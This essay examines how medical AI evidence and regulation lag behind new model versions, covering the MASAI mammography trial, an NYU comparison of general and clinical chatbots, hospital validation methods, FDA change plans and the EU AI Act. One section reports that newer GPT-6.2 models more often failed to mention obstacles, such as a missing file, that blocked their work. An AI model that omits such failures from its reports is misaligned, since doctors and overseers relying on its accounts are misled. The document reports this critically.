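Two professions can suggest that good feedback keeps judgment up to date, but they cannot prove it. The Hurricane Center has decades of practice in testing new models, works directly with DeepMind and sees many forecasts side by side, and any of these might matter as much as the scores. No one asked its forecasters to estimate each model's error before and after an update, so their good judgment is only inferred from how they used the models. Experiments that showed the correct answers to only some participants are better evidence of cause, but they mostly tested students and online volunteers.

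Medicine itself offers a closer comparison, because its feedback varies so much in speed. A tool that predicts tomorrow's blood test could be scored almost like a hurricane model, while a cancer that a screening tool misses may not be discovered for two years. If feedback is the main cause, the same doctors should notice much sooner when the blood-test tool gets better or worse than when the screening tool does.

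## Whether published evidence and regulation keep pace with new versions

Many published studies of AI tools for doctors describe versions that developers have already replaced, and regulators control updates to some medical AI but not to many of the chatbots that doctors use. Journals, hospitals and regulators could help by testing each new version. The National Hurricane Center does something similar by scoring its forecasting models against every storm, so no forecaster has to work out alone whether a model has improved.

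### How old the evidence is when it appears

*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara. Researchers finished recruiting women in December 2022 and published the main results in January 2026. About two years of that delay were unavoidable because they had to wait to see which women developed cancers that screening had not found.

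Chatbot studies can be much quicker, but chatbots also change faster. In December 2025, researchers at NYU Langone submitted a comparison of general and clinical chatbots to *Nature Medicine*. The first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covered GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. During review, the researchers replaced all three with newer models and reran the tests. By the summer after publication, two of the replacements had successors too.

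| Study | Version tested | Data collected | Published | Newer version by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Transpara 1.7.0 | Recruitment April 2021 to December 2022 | January 2026 | A 2.x release |
| Epic sepsis alerts at two county hospitals | First model | Up to January 2024 | November 2025 | Second model, released in 2022 |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 with special instructions | December 2024 to January 2025 | 2026 | GPT-5 series |
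| METR's first developer trial | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude 4 series |
| Vishwanath and colleagues, final version | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | General models in February 2026 | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by that summer |

METR published within weeks of its last measurements, but the models it described already had successors. Faster publishing would help, but it could not keep the evidence current on its own.

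A delay matters more when the tool is changing quickly. Suppose a study measures an error rate of 10%, and the rate then halves every year. Four months later it is 7.9%, and 22 months later, the delay in the Epic study, it is 2.8%. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile when the error rate was above 5%, so a doctor relying on the study would be right to keep checking after four months but would be wasting time after 22. If an update made the tool worse, even a study from last week could understate the error rate.

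An old study can also still be relevant, because the version it tested matters more than its date. Many hospitals were still using Epic's first sepsis model in 2025, so the November paper described the tool their staff were using. Staff at a hospital with the second model could have read the same paper and wrongly concluded that their own alerts were no good. Readers can tell whether a study applies to their tool only if both the paper and the hospital specify the version.

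### General chatbots against clinical ones

The final NYU comparison is unusually recent, but it doesn't establish which kind of chatbot doctors should rely on. The researchers tested the three general models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools built for clinicians. They used 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with rules for scoring the replies.

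They also collected 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own GPT chatbot during routine care. Twelve American physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. The comparison also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

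| System | Average physician rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Their ratings of individual answers often differed, but usually by no more than one point. Each average is based on about 300 ratings. The systems did not differ detectably in how often they gave harmful or invented information.

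OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, so the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The physicians' notes make that doubtful. Of the notes on low-scoring answers, 13 described OpenEvidence as disorganised, but 15 mentioned missing clinical content and 12 a missing safety warning. Writing a note was optional, so the counts are only a rough guide.

#### The objection to AI graders

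Reviewers objected most strongly to the HealthBench scores. The journal's *Peer Review File* records that the researchers had originally used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade answers on HealthBench, which is OpenAI's own test, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored among the highest. A grader from the same company might give higher scores to answers written in a familiar style, even if it had never seen them before.

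The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also the three general models in the comparison, so each helped grade its own answers, while neither clinical tool had a vote. Majority voting prevents a single model's vote from passing its own answer, but it doesn't correct for a preference that all three share. A reviewer noted that some circularity remained, and the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence.

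The physicians' ratings avoid this problem but have others. The machine learning researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. The questions may also have favoured general models, because all 100 came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general chatbot. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both kinds of tool, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, the sample would contain too few of the questions for which they prefer OpenEvidence.

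Version differences may also have affected the result. The researchers used the clinical tools in autumn 2025 and again in February 2026, but collected all the general models' answers in February. If the final exam and HealthBench scores include any autumn answers, they partly reflect older versions of the clinical tools. The researchers identified these tools only by month of use, so nobody can check exactly which versions they tested.

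#### A study with the opposite result

OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that they published the paper after it refused. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed the relevant interests. UpToDate objected that outsiders cannot reproduce the test because the researchers published only samples of the clinicians' questions. But publishing all the questions could let them into the models' training data, which would make the test less useful.

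A later preprint reached the opposite conclusion. In it, 149 physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on every measure, including accuracy. According to Spichak, none of the preprint's authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

Progress in general models can't explain the reversal, because the preprint tested newer versions of two of them and the same version of Gemini. OpenEvidence may have improved in the meantime. The questions, the raters and the company's involvement also differed, and any of these could explain the result. Together, the two papers give a doctor little reason to switch tools, although a doctor who read only one would have a confident answer.

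### Updates that are better and worse at once

A single score can hide an important decline. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks. But in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

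The same failure would matter in medicine, although these were not medical tests. Suppose a doctor uses an AI agent to summarise patients' records, and a file fails to open for one patient in ten. If the old version mentions 95% of these failures, a summary with no warning is incomplete about 0.6% of the time. If the new version mentions only 80%, the figure is 2.2%. A doctor who had learned to trust summaries without warnings would now be wrong about four times as often, even if the new summaries were clearer and more accurate in every other way.

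This is another backward compatibility problem, but here the user has come to depend on the tool's warnings rather than its answers. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. The same model can therefore behave differently in two products, and a test in one may not apply to the other.

Even reviews from launch week can describe the wrong version. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports early testers' complaints that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing a task and gave confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, a professional who read their reviews would have thought poorly of a version the public never used. The complaints may still have been fair, since OpenAI accepted that the user experience still needed work.

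### Testing each version in the hospital

A hospital can avoid much of this confusion by testing the version it is about to use on its own patients. Reviewers pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools from 34 sites. TechTarget reports that three of the models performed below the range Epic had given for them, and that results varied greatly between studies. The reviewers called for local validation, and Epic replied that it gives customers the same advice.

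The cheapest first step is for the hospital to run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases with known outcomes and look at those where only one version is right. Suppose the new version corrects 7% of cases and gets another 2% newly wrong, raising reliability from 90% to 95%. About 280 cases would be enough to detect the improvement with the confidence of a trial, compared with 434 for each version if the hospital tested them on different patients. The set would also contain five or six new errors, which staff could check for a common factor, such as a particular scanner or age group.

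Testing on past cases cannot reveal every problem, because patients and record-keeping change. The hospital can next run the new version silently, so that it makes predictions about current patients but nobody treating them sees the results. This also measures accuracy more cleanly, because once staff see a correct alert and treat the patient early, the illness may never develop and the alert can look false.

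A hospital with two sepsis cases a day would need to run a model silently for about 94 days to estimate, to within 7 percentage points, the share of cases it finds, if the true share is about 60%. That is reasonable for a sepsis model that changes every few years, but too slow for a chatbot whose developer may release another version before the test ends. For chatbots, the hospital would have to depend more on past cases and on monitoring after release.

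Hospital staff could check 50 randomly chosen answers each week and investigate if five or more are wrong. With a tool that is 98% reliable, this rule would raise a false alarm about once in six years. If an update cut reliability to 85%, staff would have an 89% chance of detecting the decline within the first week. At 5 minutes a check, this would take just over four hours a week for the whole hospital. A single doctor who verified five cases a week would need ten weeks to check 50.

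Doctors also need to know the results. The screen could show the version, the date of the hospital's last test and the score, for example "version 4.2, tested here in March, right in 266 of 280 cases". A doctor who gave up on version 3 would then have a specific reason to try again, and one who relied on it would know that the old evidence no longer applied. The label might still do little to change doctors' habits. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, showing people examples of the AI's work beforehand did little to improve their calibration. A hospital should therefore test the label on some wards before relying on it.

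None of this works if the developer can replace the model at any time. The hospital's contract could require the developer to give notice of each change, keep the current version running until the new one passes the hospital's tests, and let the hospital return to the previous version if monitoring finds a problem. But a fixed version becomes outdated, as CORA's did, so the contract should also set a deadline for the hospital to test the next one.

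### What American and European rules require

American device law used to be poorly suited to frequent updates, because a developer who changed approved software in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness generally had to apply again. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

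The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things in a plan:

- a description of the specific changes the developer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the pass mark and how users will hear about the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another

The developer of a mammography program might, for example, plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The protocol could require that the new version find at least as many cancers as the old one on a separate set of images, with no more false alarms. If the new version fails, the developer cannot release it under the plan. The developer also cannot use the plan to give the program a different purpose, such as predicting heart disease.

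These plans work well for predictable improvements. They are harder to use when a developer replaces the underlying model, because nobody can list in advance everything that a new general model will do differently. A pass mark for average accuracy would also miss a shift in errors from one group of patients to another, unless the protocol sets a separate mark for each group.

Many chatbots for doctors may not need FDA approval. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if it does not analyse medical images and if professionals can review the basis for its advice so that they need not rely primarily on it. The exemption requires that doctors be able to check the advice, but the harm depends on whether they actually check it. The dermatology physicians could read the passages that CORA cited, yet they often abandoned a correct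 answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

The European Union's AI Act addresses the doctor's role more directly. It treats AI as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

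These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the duties start for these devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2028.

The Act's oversight rules address over-reliance on AI much more than under-reliance. A hospital could comply with Article 14 even if its doctors routinely overruled an excellent tool. Training may not reduce automation bias much, since planted errors still misled the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. The Act has an equivalent of the American change plans. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the developer specified in the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

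### Cost, small hospitals and delay

Most of the work in testing every version comes at the start. If experts need 15 minutes to settle the right answer for each of 280 cases, the set takes 70 hours to build. Testing another version then takes little work if the hospital can send the questions automatically. But the NYU researchers had to enter every question into the clinical tools by hand, because neither company offered the public automatic access. Hospitals that buy such tools could make access for testing a condition of the purchase.

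Small hospitals may not have the staff or the patients for this. Ten of them could contribute 28 cases each and share the results. But Epic's first sepsis model performed much better at some health systems than at others, so an average over ten hospitals might not reflect performance at any of them. Each hospital could also run a small test of its own, which would miss a modest difference but reveal a serious failure.

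General chatbots are a harder case because doctors often open them on their own accounts and a hospital cannot keep the old version running. Developers or independent groups therefore have to do the testing, and developers already do some. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate set of test results for an October update. It includes health questions, but they come from HealthBench, which OpenAI created. The paediatrician Joel Selanikio told Spichak that medicine lacks a framework for continued evaluation of both kinds of chatbot. A medical society could provide one by keeping a private set of questions, testing every major release on it within days, and replacing some of the questions each year.

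The most serious objection to testing new versions before use is that it delays better tools for patients. Suppose a hospital uses a tool for 1,000 cases a week without checking the answers, and the current version is wrong in 10% of them. A new version has a 90% chance of being wrong in only 5% of cases and a 10% chance of being wrong in 25%. If the hospital tests for four weeks before switching, it misses the chance to prevent 180 errors on average. If it switches at once, it risks 15 extra errors on average for each week it would take to notice a bad version.

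On these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if a bad version would go unnoticed for more than 12 weeks. A hospital that samples 50 answers a week would usually notice much sooner, if staff can tell at once whether an answer is right. With a tool that reads mammograms, a missed cancer may take two years to appear, so waiting is well worthwhile by the same calculation. A one-day test on past cases makes sense for both kinds of tool because it delays a good version so little.
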